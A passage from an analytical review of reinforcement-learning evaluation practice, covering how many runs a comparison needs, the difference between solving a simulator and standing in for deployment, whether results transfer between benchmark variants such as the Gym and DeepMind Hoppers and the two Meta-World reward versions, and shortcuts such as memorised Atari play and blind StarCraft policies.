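With equal weights, the intervals missed the true value too often when there were fewer than 50 runs per pairing, and one variant of the adversarial scheme needed 100. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs per pairing. Even at 100 runs, the average interval was 0.15 wide with equal weights and 0.18 with adversarial weights, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more unless it was ahead everywhere.

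These numbers seem to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that intervals for the interquartile mean were good with only ten runs per game, partly because Jordan and colleagues set a stricter standard. They required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, and they counted two algorithms as different only if their intervals didn't overlap. The second requirement alone roughly doubles the number of runs needed, compared with estimating the difference between the two algorithms directly. Showing that an algorithm beats one named rival can therefore take fewer runs than ranking eight methods.

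Doing many runs can still take a lot of computing time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on 50-odd Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. At that rate, 100 runs would take about 55 years for each method. Faster simulators reduce this time considerably. The rewritten games of Delfosse and colleagues allow 100 million training steps in under an hour, so 100 runs on 45 games would take about six months on one GPU, or a week on 27. For small environments, computing time is therefore no longer much of an excuse for doing only a few runs. It remains a serious obstacle for language models, where few groups could train 99 models with each of two methods to establish a gain of 2 points.

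When researchers lack the resources for the runs, they can at least moderate their claims. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined ten leaderboards from different areas of machine learning. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, at least one property that people commonly associate with being better did not hold, and the lead often came from a few unusual datasets. Oh recommends wording claims to match the results, which requires no new experiments.

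### Experiments that test an explanation

Jordan and colleagues also object that a ranking shows which method did better but not why, a problem that would remain even if computing were free. They surveyed the reinforcement-learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 144 that were not mainly theoretical, 131 compared methods on benchmarks, but only 51 contained what Jordan and colleagues call scientific testing, which means controlled experiments designed to show how an algorithm works.

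Their own example is about exploration. An agent moves through a grid of four rooms with two goals, one 10 steps from the start with a reward of 5, the other 17 steps away with a reward of 10. A third of the time, the agent moves as if it had picked a different action. One exploration method adds a bonus of β/√n to the reward, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. With β = 1.5, the bonus falls from 1.5 the first time to 0.15 the hundredth. Another method starts episodes in states the agent has already visited, favouring those it has visited least.

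Jordan and colleagues tested whether each method improves the policy in every state or only along the usual route, whereas a benchmark would compare how much reward the methods earn. They measured how far the learned policy's values were from those of the best policy across the whole grid. The restarts improved the policy across a much larger area. To their surprise, no method came close to the optimum, which they suspect is partly because the learning rate never fell.

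They also varied β. When β was 5, the agent practically ignored the goals until the bonus had faded, and when β was too low, it tended to settle for the nearer goal. A benchmark that tested only one value of β could have favoured either exploration method without readers knowing why.

Each result is based on 100 runs, which take little compute in a grid world. For environments where even a second run would take too much compute, Jordan and colleagues suggest freezing the agent partway through training, switching its exploration method, training briefly, measuring the effect and then restoring the agent.

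Like benchmark scores, the results of this kind of experiment may not transfer. Restarts may not have the same effect in a game where the agent processes its observations with a neural network as they do in four rooms. But an explanation is easier to check in a new environment than a score is. Researchers can test whether the environment has states that the agent rarely reaches, whether restarts take it there, and whether its policy improves as a result. Jordan and colleagues would reserve benchmarks for checking afterwards that an idea works outside controlled conditions.

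*Learning to Play* (2026) gives benchmarks more credit, arguing that clear ones were instrumental in the progress of deep reinforcement learning because they let researchers see which ideas worked. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds that benchmarks coordinate research and expose failures that prompt new theory. These claims are compatible with the analysis of how many runs a comparison needs. That number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between methods, so if σ is 5 points, a handful of runs can establish a gain of 20. Benchmarks were therefore useful when methods improved by large margins, but they are much less useful for ranking methods that are nearly equal.

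### Solving a simulator or standing in for the world

The restart method in the four-rooms grid world lets the experimenter place the agent anywhere, but nobody can put a power station into any state they like. Rawat calls the researcher's position "simulator omnipotence" because the researcher owns the process that generates the data and can easily produce millions of episodes.

Vandergrift and colleagues don't object to using this power when the aim is to solve the simulator, as when a games researcher wants the strongest Go player. But many researchers use a simulator as a stand-in for learning in deployment. In deployment, as the paper uses the term, an agent learns in a single environment whose dynamics the practitioner does not control, and the rewards it collects while learning count. The two aims call for different experiments.

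| | Solving a simulator | Standing in for learning in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the environment | Any number | One |
| Restarting from a chosen state, or trying one action several times from the same state | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Suitable methods | Any, including planning in the simulator itself and parallel tuning | Those that learn from one stream of experience, including planning with a learned model |
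| Measures of success | Return of the best policy found, total computing | Average return over the whole of learning, experience needed |

A training run can succeed by one measure and fail by the other. Suppose an agent's average return is 100 in the first quarter of training, 900 in the second, 300 in the third and 100 in the last. Someone solving a simulator can save the policy from the second quarter and report 900, but an agent learning in deployment averages 350 over the whole run and is getting worse. Vandergrift and colleagues show a real case in which PPO's return collapsed during 50 million steps, though the best saved policy still performed well.

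Henderson and colleagues distinguished these two views in 2017, but papers still mix them. Even researchers who want the best policy often don't report it. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained PPO in seven environments with 30 seeds each and found that common ways of choosing which policy to report, such as taking the last one, can yield a policy considerably worse than the best.

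### Copies, resets, tuning and rollouts

Vandergrift and colleagues illustrate the confusion with three experiments and a thought experiment. One experiment uses PQN, a method that learns Q-values from many copies of an environment at once. It compares 128 copies of a miniature version of the Atari game Asterix with a single copy. PQN performed worse with the single copy when the other settings were left at their defaults. Collecting 4,096 steps before each update, as many as the 128 copies collect together, eliminated the drop in performance, but learning was still much slower.

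Some of that slowness comes from how they counted steps. One step on their horizontal axis is a step in every copy, so at any point the agent with 128 copies has had 128 times as much experience as an agent with one. This count is fair if elapsed time is what matters. In a plant that allows one action every five minutes, five million steps would take nearly 48 years, while 128 plants would supply them in about 136 days. But the experiment doesn't compare PQN with another method on a single copy, so it doesn't show that parallel copies change which method is better.

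In another experiment, Vandergrift and colleagues trained PPO on Mountain Car for four million steps. One version regularly restarted in a random state during the first half. It learned a better policy than ordinary PPO and kept its lead after the restarts stopped. The researchers take this as a sign of what people lose when they solve a simulator without resets. However, they drew the starting positions between 0.2 and 0.8, while the goal is at 0.5 and episodes normally begin near −0.5, so many restarts put the car close to the goal or past it. The gain came from resets combined with knowledge of where the goal is, which someone facing an unfamiliar simulator may not have.

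The thought experiment concerns hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. The Rainbow algorithm has 25 of them. If a researcher tries five values for each of ten settings and trains for a million steps each time, the published curve shows only the final run and leaves out the 50 million steps before it. Those steps have no consequences in a simulator, but a water company would suffer the effects of every bad setting its agent tried.

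Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence that tuning affects how well an agent performs. Their method tunes an agent on only the first part of its lifetime, then fixes the settings. In two environments, they tuned DQN on 100,000 steps and ran it for 10 million. It performed poorly over its lifetime, whichever of three criteria they used to pick the settings. Short tuning periods tended to favour high learning rates. In one environment, tuning on 1 per cent of the lifetime selected a rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it selected 0.0001. Some modified versions of DQN performed surprisingly well with limited tuning, so a ranking of methods may depend on how much tuning the researcher allows.

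The remaining experiment compares evaluation rollouts with returns during learning. Most papers pause training now and then, freeze the policy, switch off its exploratory actions and measure its return in fresh episodes. An agent learning in deployment has to explore and accept any resulting loss in return. For DQN in a miniature Breakout and SAC in HalfCheetah, the rollout curves were smoother and higher than the returns during learning, though Vandergrift and colleagues concede that the gap was not very big. It could be much larger elsewhere. Suppose a frozen policy never fails, but during training the agent acts at random 1 per cent of the time and any random action is fatal. The agent would then survive only 13 per cent of its 200-step training episodes.

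### Go-Explore and Dreamer

Go-Explore achieved high scores on Atari games with very rare rewards by returning the simulator to promising states and exploring from there. Some researchers called this cheating. Vandergrift and colleagues think a clear statement of purpose would have settled the dispute, since resets are legitimate if the goal is to solve Atari. They are a shortcut only if the scores are supposed to show how well an agent would explore an environment that cannot be reset.

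Dreamer, which achieved state-of-the-art results in Minecraft, is a less clear case. It plans with a learned model of the game. Vandergrift and colleagues read this as a sign that Minecraft stands in for the world, because an agent built to solve Minecraft could plan more accurately in the game itself. Dreamer's creators also suggest that its abilities could help robots learn in the real world, but training it on 64 copies of the game conflicts with that suggestion. The learned model is weak evidence of purpose, because Vandergrift and colleagues themselves list planning with a learned model as suitable for both aims, and such a model may take less computation to run than the game.

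### Objections to the distinction

Vandergrift and colleagues agree that a paper's purpose is sometimes clear from context, as when researchers train a controller for a particular fusion reactor. Their argument that it isn't always clear is convincing for Atari, because researchers have used the games both as tasks to solve and as tests of general ability. Some have described them as a test of general ability while reporting only the best saved policy.

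Some researchers might prefer to work as fast as possible in simulation and deal with deployment later. Vandergrift and colleagues answer that these researchers should still state their aim. This is a large concession, because researchers would no longer have to train on a single copy, only add a sentence to the paper, much like the settings Castro wants papers to report. The smaller demand is also a strength, since the sentence takes almost no effort to write and helps readers see which scores they can compare.

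A third objection is that everyone already knows agents do worse in deployment. The reply is that better algorithms may overcome noise or missing information, but no algorithm can create another copy of the world. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a company with a hundred identical robots has something close to a hundred copies, and a recommendation system serves many users at once. Vandergrift and colleagues count all of the system's users as one environment, which makes the claim true largely by definition.

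They also defend solving simulators, citing results in chip design, Go and poker, though purists would count any exploitation of a simulator as bad design. They argue that solving a simulator can be the goal itself rather than a step towards using the policy in reality. For example, a search for a faster way to multiply matrices is complete once it finds one.

A more serious difficulty is that most users of these methods may not have their agents learn in deployment. In *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin and colleagues (2026) want the field to move away from what they call the current paradigm of training an agent and then fixing its policy. Under that paradigm, a company trains in as many copies of its own simulator as it likes and deploys the best policy it finds, and the standard metrics suit this use quite well. But the company's simulator is not Atari or MuJoCo,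 so a published score helps it choose a method only if results transfer between simulators. Vandergrift and colleagues mention using one simulator as a stand-in for solving others, but leave this use outside their argument.

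## Does a result in one environment carry over to a similar one?

Voelcker and colleagues tested whether results transfer between the Gym and DeepMind Control versions of Hopper. This ought to be an easy case, because both versions use the same physics engine and have the same aim of hopping forward without falling over.

### The two Hoppers

The Gym robot has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, connected by three motorised joints. The DeepMind version adds another link to the torso and a fourth joint. Each version also follows the rules of its own suite. The DeepMind reward stays between 0 and 1. Gym ends the episode when the robot falls, while in the DeepMind version the episode continues and a fallen robot gets no reward for the rest of the 1,000 steps.

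The termination rule changes the data an untrained agent collects. If the agent falls after 20 steps, 1,000 steps in Gym give it 50 attempts, while the same number in the DeepMind version may give it one attempt followed by 980 steps on the floor. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy example movements, used early termination partly for this reason. Without it, most of the early data shows a character struggling on the ground, and the network uses much of its capacity on those states. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which simulates rats and insects, also ends episodes early so that the training data excludes states the agent can't recover from.

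Voelcker and colleagues compared three reinforcement-learning methods. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns Q-values and a policy from real experience. MBPO (model-based policy optimisation) adds a learned model of the environment to SAC and trains mostly on transitions the model generates. ALM (aligned latent models) also learns a model, which works on a compressed representation of the observations. The original papers for all three methods reported results from Gym. The researchers ran each method with its published settings and 30 seeds, and added a third environment, the Gym Hopper with termination switched off.

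| | Gym | Gym without termination | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solves the task | About the same | Learns, but struggles |
| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggles | No reward |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | About the same | No reward |

Someone choosing a method from the Gym results alone would pick one of the model-based ones, but the DeepMind results favor SAC. Moderate tuning didn't fix the poor DeepMind results of MBPO or ALM. TD-MPC2, another model-based method, does well on the DeepMind Hopper, so learning a model doesn't by itself cause poor performance there.

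The middle column is the most informative part of the study because it differs from the first by only one rule. Removing termination is enough to hurt MBPO but hardly affects ALM, so although both methods fail on the DeepMind version, they apparently fail for different reasons.

### Moving skills and static poses

The fourth method in the study, DIAYN, ignores the environment's reward altogether. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, designed it to discover a set of different skills that later training can build on. At the start of each episode the method draws a skill Z at random and follows it to the end. It maximises

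I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S) = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z],

where S is the state, A the action, H entropy and I mutual information. On the right-hand side, H[Z] is constant because the method always draws skills with equal probability. Lowering H[Z|S] makes it easier to tell from the state which skill the agent is following, and raising H[A|S,Z] makes each skill act as randomly as it can.

A second network, the discriminator, estimates from the current state s the probability q(z|s) that the agent is following skill z. The agent's reward at each step is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With 20 equally likely skills, the reward is log 20, or about 3.0, when the state fully identifies the skill, and 0 when it provides no information about the skill.

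Eysenbach and colleagues reported skills for balancing, diving, and hopping forwards and backwards in the Gym Hopper. Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 skills in the DeepMind version of Hopper. In almost all the skills they show, the robot moved into a particular contorted position within the first 50 to 100 steps and stayed there.

The reward explains why. Without termination, a robot that collapses into a recognisable heap collects about 3.0 per step for the rest of the episode, or roughly 3,000 in all (ignoring the discount). If the episode ends when the robot falls at step 50, it collects about 150. To earn more, the agent has to stay upright, and a one-legged robot has few ways to do that without moving. DIAYN's formula rewards skills that look different but has no term for movement, so in Gym the incentive to move came from the termination rule.

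This is the study's clearest case of an environment rule determining what an agent learns, but the experiment doesn't isolate the rule. Voelcker and colleagues ran DIAYN only in the DeepMind version, which also has an extra joint and different physics. The different reward can't be responsible, since DIAYN doesn't use it. In the original DIAYN paper, the agent learned to run and do flips in Gym's HalfCheetah, which never ends an episode early, so removing termination doesn't always produce static poses. Removing it may matter most for a body that falls easily and can lie on the floor in many distinct ways.

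Other rules have a similar influence to early termination. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) examined eight choices that designers of walking and running tasks must make, including the starting states, the control frequency and the torque limits. They concluded that such choices strongly affect whether learning succeeds and contribute to the brittleness of many published results.

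### Are they simply different tasks?

Voelcker and colleagues accept that the two Hoppers have different actions, observations, rewards and stopping rules, but argue that these differences should not matter so much. They are answering a possible objection from defenders of the benchmarks, that nobody should expect the same results in both environments. If the field aims to find general learning methods, they argue, a method that works on one hopping robot ought to work on another with the same objective. They also point out that the ranking of image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, has held up in a replication.

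The ImageNet comparison is a little unfair, because that replication collected new photographs for the same task and did not intentionally change anything else. The rest of the reply is stronger. If the Hoppers are different tasks, then "hopping" doesn't describe what the Gym result is about, and the result needs a better description. Papers that introduced methods with Gym results rarely limited their claims to three-jointed hoppers with early termination.

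Voelcker and colleagues propose vocabulary for such descriptions. The *purpose* is the overall aim of the field, such as general intelligence. *Problems* are concrete challenges on the way to it. A *property* is a category that people use to describe and group environments, such as "legged robot". A *measurable quantity* is a number for testing whether the grouping is meaningful. For example, someone who suspects that the relevant property of the DeepMind Hopper is that mistakes are hard to undo might measure the fraction of time an untrained agent spends on the floor.

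They want these quantities to be computable in any benchmark so that people can compare suites. They also expect the quantities to be entangled. In a game played from pixels, for example, a measure of exploration difficulty may partly reflect how hard the images are to interpret. The definitions are also somewhat circular, because one needs problems to know which quantities to measure, and quantities to know which problems are within reach. They compare this with early physics, where Newton's definition of force was useful long before anyone had to revise it for atoms. The proposal is sensible but thin, as they more or less admit, because it names the missing pieces but doesn't include a tested property.

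### Looking for the property that matters

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found that the problem extends far beyond Hopper. They compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks, with six seeds each. MBPO learned at least as well as SAC on all the Gym tasks. On the DeepMind tasks it roughly matched SAC at best, and on several it never improved on a random policy. ALM showed a similar pattern when they compared it with a version that trained its policy only on real data. They also tried 174 combinations of settings on two of the tasks, over 441 runs, and found no consistent improvement.

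Early termination can't explain the whole gap, because MBPO did fairly well on the walking robot in both suites, although the DeepMind walker has no early termination either. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil listed many other differences. For example, Gym's humanoid has stiffer, more heavily damped joints, and Gym computes motion with smaller time steps and a more accurate method. They concluded that the gap was fundamental and that modern techniques could not close it.

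The same two researchers overturned that conclusion within a year. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of the failure to two details of MBPO's learned model. They worked mainly with a task in which a humanoid has to stand up.

The first detail is the scale of the rewards. MBPO trains one network, with a single objective, to predict both the change in the state and the reward. The DeepMind rewards never exceed 1 and are small next to the state variables, so errors in predicting them add little to the objective, and training does little to correct them. The network predicted rewards near zero even for states where the real reward was well above zero. By default, 95 per cent of the data in each MBPO update comes from the model. The part of the agent that estimates returns therefore learned to give low estimates for almost every action,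 which left the policy with nothing to improve towards.

Second, the model follows standard practice by predicting the change in state rather than the next state itself. This made its predictions much more uncertain in the humanoid task than in Gym's walker.

The repair rescales rewards and states separately and has the model predict the next state directly. Either change alone left returns low, but together they let MBPO beat SAC in five of the seven DeepMind tasks where it had failed completely, and it kept its good results on all six Gym tasks. Two later methods built on MBPO also failed on the humanoid task until they received the same repair, even though both have safeguards against unreliable synthetic data. The flaw went unnoticed during the development of all three methods because it did not show up in Gym.

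The two tasks still unsolved are both Hopper tasks. The DeepMind Hopper's observations include a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, but MBPO's model is suited to quantities that vary smoothly. After the researchers removed the sensor, the repaired method matched SAC at standing but not at hopping. Something else must also be wrong, since even a perfect model, which would predict the sensor correctly, did not bring MBPO up to SAC's level on Hopper in the 2024 experiments.

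For MBPO, the properties that affect whether a result carries over include the size of the rewards relative to the state variables and sudden jumps in the observations. The label "legged robot" doesn't indicate either. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, so two environments that differ only in reward scale are equivalent for a perfect learner, but a real algorithm may perform differently on them.

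### Two reward functions under one name

Meta-World, a suite of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, accidentally provided another test of how much rewards matter. Researchers use it to train a single agent on many tasks at once, such as opening a drawer or picking up an object, and score the agent by its average success rate. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+* that new reward functions replaced the original ones at some point, without documentation. In the pick-and-place task, the original reward (V1) starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 on success. The replacement (V2) runs from 0 to 10, and with V2, returns are much more similar across tasks.

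Later papers copied success rates from earlier ones without knowing that the rewards differed. McLean and colleagues reran the methods under both versions of the rewards, with ten seeds each. The table shows success rates in per cent for three of the methods (SM, PaCo and MOORE), next to the figures that one 2024 publication had listed together.

| | SM | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, as published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
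| 10 tasks, rerun with V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| 10 tasks, rerun with V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| 50 tasks, as published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| 50 tasks, rerun with V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| 50 tasks, rerun with V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

In the published comparison on ten tasks, MOORE leads SM by 17 points, but this lead came from comparing scores across two environments that shared a name, V1 and V2. SM's published score is almost exactly its V1 result, while the published scores of MOORE and the third method are far closer to their V2 results. When all three methods learn from V2, SM is slightly ahead of MOORE.

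Results transferred better in the reruns than this mistake suggests. On ten tasks, SM ranks first, MOORE second and PaCo third under both reward functions. On 50 tasks, SM and MOORE are within a point of each other under both, with PaCo behind. The large change in rewards altered every score but barely changed the ranking. Rankings changed more between the two Hoppers and between different subsets of Atari games. The size of the lead did not transfer, however, as PaCo trails SM by 45 points on ten tasks under V1 and by 11 under V2.

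McLean and colleagues suggest that the V1 rewards are harder to learn from because a network that learns Q-values for many tasks does badly when some tasks give far larger rewards than others. Results for meta-learning methods, which train an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks, fit this explanation. MAML, which fits its estimate of returns in a way that keeps the learning signal small, did equally well under both versions of the rewards. RL², which includes the raw reward in the agent's observations, did much worse under V1.

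The new release of Meta-World keeps both reward functions and requires the user to choose one. McLean and colleagues also advise researchers to report which version they used and to rerun rival methods instead of copying their published results. Rerunning matters more, because a researcher can't report a version that nobody recorded. McLean and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results of another method, PCGrad, and think its developers probably used a version of the suite that no longer exists.

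### Unseen levels

In all the comparisons so far, researchers trained the method afresh in each environment. A separate question is whether a trained policy still works when the environment changes slightly. An early benchmark for this split the levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* into a training set and a test set, but there were so few training levels that agents struggled to generalise at all, and progress was hard to measure. CoinRun, a simple platform game, solved this by generating as many levels as the experimenter wanted. It later became the first of Procgen's 16 games.

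In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, then tested them on levels they had not seen. With small training sets, agents did far better on the training levels than on new ones in almost every game. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Past a certain size, a larger training set also improved scores on the training levels, whereas in supervised learning training performance usually falls as the training set grows. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set of levels contains easy ones that prepare the agent for hard ones.

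In some games, agents trained on 500 levels scored about the same on those levels and new ones only because they played both badly, so the gap between the scores has to be read alongside the scores themselves. Test levels from the same generator also share all its patterns, such as where CoinRun places the coin, so success on them doesn't show what the agent would do if one of those patterns changed.

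Methods developed on Atari did not always work on Procgen. Rainbow learned almost nothing there with its default settings, which were developed on Atari. It improved greatly once Cobbe and colleagues ran it on eight parallel workers and averaged their updates, which makes learning more stable when levels vary a lot. Even then, PPO was much more consistent across the 16 games, although Rainbow was clearly better in several. The version of PPO tuned on Procgen also gave competitive results on Atari. A network often used for Atari almost completely failed to train on Procgen, while larger networks improved learning speed and performance on new levels.

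### When a gap is not a failure to generalise

Sometimes no agent could have avoided a drop in score on new levels. Irpan and Song (2019) argue in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a benchmark for generalisation should allow a single policy to be optimal in every training and test environment. Supervised learning meets this condition almost automatically. For example, darkening a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label, so one classifier can be right about both versions.

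To state the idea precisely, let θ stand for whatever varies between environments, such as the layout of a level or the strength of gravity, and let R_θ(π) be the expected return of policy π in environment θ. After training on n environments θ₁, …, θₙ, the generalisation gap is

(1/n) Σ R_θᵢ(π) − E[ R_θ(π) ],

the average return on the training environments minus the average over all environments that the benchmark can produce.

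Irpan and Song use gravity as an example of how the condition can fail. Many simulated robots observe only the positions and speeds of their joints, and a single such observation doesn't show how strong gravity is. In an example with invented numbers, a robot has to jump over a ditch. Gravity is low in half of all worlds and high in the other half, and the robot can push softly, moderately or hard.

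| Push | Return in low gravity | Return in high gravity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Moderate | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hard | 2 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose the training set contains three worlds, and two of them happen to have low gravity. A soft push averages (10 + 10 + 2)/3 = 7.3 across the three and a moderate push averages 7, so a perfect learner pushes softly. This policy averages 6 over all worlds, so the gap between its training average and its overall average is 1.3. With 100 training worlds, half of each kind, a perfect learner pushes moderately and the gap is zero.

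The agent hasn't become any better at recognising gravity. In the first case it made the best choice for its sample, and in the second it chose a compromise that is optimal in neither kind of world. Now suppose the observation includes the strength of gravity. There is then a policy that scores 10 everywhere, and the three training worlds include both kinds. If the agent still always pushes softly, it gets the same 7.3 in training and 6 overall, but these scores are now evidence of a failure, because it could have learned a better rule.

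Instead of adding the hidden parameter to the observation, a designer can let the agent remember earlier observations and actions, from which it may work out the parameter. Memory restores the condition only approximately. In the example, an agent with memory might push moderately once, see how far it goes and then push correctly. Over ten jumps it would earn 97, compared with 100 for an agent that knew the gravity from the start.

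Irpan and Song accept that an average-case compromise can be good enough in practice, such as when someone wants one robust controller for many machines. Their argument is about how to interpret the gap between training and test performance. Procgen meets their condition that a single policy can be optimal in every level reasonably well, because its designers minimized the need for memory and the screen usually shows what the agent needs. The condition may fail where a level continues past the edge of the screen, because two levels can then look the same but require different moves.

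### Controlling buildings

*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), a heating and ventilation benchmark, offers a way to detect the problem in the gravity example. It has 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 for each of six types from houses to medium-sized offices. The agent controls equipment such as fans and dampers. It loses reward as room temperatures move away from their targets and, in some tasks, for using energy. The benchmark has separate tests for changes in the goal, the building's physics, the equipment the agent can control, and the type of building.

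Taboga and colleagues studied changes in physics by training three kinds of PPO agent and comparing them on 100 houses held out from the main training set. Each specialist agent trained on one of the test houses. A shared agent trained on a stream of other houses, as did a second shared agent that could also observe five facts about the house, including its floor area and year of construction. All three kinds kept temperatures near the target in most houses. The specialists did best by a substantial margin, followed by the shared agent that observed the extra facts. Both shared agents failed badly in a few houses.

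Comparing the shared policy with specialists can reveal losses that the usual gap misses. In the gravity example, the moderate push has a gap of zero, but a specialist would score 10 in every world, so the shared policy loses 3 points everywhere. Part of the loss in the houses probably has the same cause, because giving the agent information about the building reduced that loss. The rest could be a true failure to generalise, or it could come from features such as insulation that the five facts reveal only indirectly.

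The benchmark also compares PPO with a conventional controller of the kind used in real buildings. Taboga and colleagues trained separate agents for winter and summer in eight buildings of each type. When the task was to hold a constant temperature with no charge for energy, PPO beat the controller in all eight houses in one season, with a median penalty only 9 per cent as large. In the other season it lost in all eight, with a median penalty more than three times as large. In the retail stores it lost in both seasons. Some of this variation may come from the controller being better suited to one season, but the ranking reversed between winter and summer in the same houses, so knowing that a building is a house isn't enough to predict the result.

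Even a setting with the same name and value can have different effects in similar environments. Taboga and colleagues divided energy use by a typical value for each building type and climate, so that one weight would set the same trade-off between comfort and energy everywhere. But at high weights, agents in small offices turned the system off, while temperatures in medium offices hardly changed.

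Their software also describes each building in a common format, as a graph whose nodes are rooms and pieces of equipment, with fixed attributes such as the share of a wall taken up by windows. This is closer than labels are to the shared language Voelcker and colleagues want, because it records exactly how two buildings differ, though it doesn't show which differences matter.

### What would show that environments belong together

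For claims about methods, a group of environments belongs together if the differences between methods are similar across the group. To test this, a researcher must train several methods in each environment, with enough seeds to distinguish real reversals from noise, and include some methods that weren't developed in any of the environments. All the methods in the Hopper study were developed in Gym, which made failure in the other suite more likely. The researcher also has to define the group before seeing the results, because otherwise someone defending the group could dismiss every exception as a different task.

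The natural test of whether a claim about trained agents carries over is whether one policy does about as well in each environment as a policy trained only in that environment. If it doesn't, giving the policy more information helps to show whether it lacked information or generalised poorly.

Neither test identifies which shared property puts environments in the same group. To find it, researchers have to change one environment into another one step at a time. The two Hoppers differ in the extra joint, the rewards, the termination rule and the physical details. Voelcker and colleagues changed one of these when they switched off termination in Gym. Testing every combination of the four differences requires 16 versions, so three methods with 30 seeds each would need 1,440 runs. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's faster MBPO code completes 36 runs of 500,000 steps in about four days on one graphics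 processor. At that speed, the whole experiment would take about 160 days on one processor, or a little over a week on 20.

Whether a result carries over probably depends on the method. For SAC and ALM, Gym Hopper with and without termination behave like the same environment, but for MBPO they don't. A useful description of a group of similar environments would therefore have to name the methods it applies to, much as a measure of difficulty has to assume a particular kind of learner.

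## Does a high score require the ability the environment is said to test?

If the same shortcut works in every environment in a group, a method can do well in all of them even though none of its trained agents has the ability the environments are supposed to test. Its results then carry over from one environment to another without showing that ability. Researchers look for such shortcuts by training a policy that ignores its observations, by changing the environment after training, or by giving the agent information it would otherwise have to remember.

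### Memorised Atari games

The original Arcade Learning Environment was deterministic, so an agent could score well by memorising one good sequence of actions (an open-loop policy). Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, an algorithm that some of them wrote to exploit this. It stores every history it has tried as a branch of a tree. The same actions always lead to the same result, so it needs to try a branch only once to know its score. It follows the best branch found so far and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. It never applies what it learned on one screen to a similar screen, yet in 2015 it outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

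Random idle steps at the start of an episode do little to prevent this, because they give a game only about 30 starting states and the Brute can build a separate tree from each.

Sticky actions work better. At every frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the last one it executed. An agent that responds to what is on the screen loses little, because with a frame skip of 4 the chance that its action never takes effect is 1 in 256. But a memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the game. If it contains 20 changes of action, all 20 take effect on time in only 0.3 per cent of episodes. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions.

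| | Brute, without | Brute, with | DQN, without | DQN, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute scores about as well as random play in Seaquest and Space Invaders. Replacing some actions with random ones would also prevent memorisation from working, but a random action could push a careful player off the pyramid in Qbert. Sticky actions only repeat actions the agent chose, so the agent can avoid falling by choosing to do nothing before it lands on an edge.

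Determinism could also cause benchmarks to rank agents wrongly. Machado and colleagues reproduce a 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone with two versions of one agent. The version that memorised did better in the deterministic games, while the version trained with random disturbances did better under several kinds of mild noise. Sticky actions are now the default, so exact memorisation is mostly a problem in older Atari results.

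### Open-loop policies in StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) had a similar weakness. Each agent controls one unit in a battle against an army run by the game's built-in program. Agents see only what is near their own unit and can't send each other messages, so researchers used SMAC to test cooperation between agents with partial information. But each scenario began with the same units in the same places every time.

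In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) used two leading methods, MAPPO and QMIX, to train "blind" policies that observed only the time step and the unit's ID number. In at least four of the 14 scenarios, MAPPO's blind policy did as well as one with the usual observations. In others it did clearly worse but still won often. There were only four scenarios in which both methods' blind policies failed.

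Failing to find a good open-loop policy is weaker evidence than finding one. In a scenario with two allied units against 64 enemies, blind MAPPO learned nothing, but blind QMIX did well. If an environment has no randomness, an optimal open-loop policy exists, even if it is hard to find.

The blind policies also undermine SMAC as a test of partial observability. If a unit can win without seeing anything, the information hidden from it can't matter much.

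Ellis and colleagues supported this with a second analysis, predicting a trained QMIX agent's Q-values from the time step alone. The error was between 5 and 10 per cent of the average Q-value for most of an episode. This evidence is less convincing, because an agent chooses between actions by comparing their Q-values, which can easily differ by less than 10 per cent.

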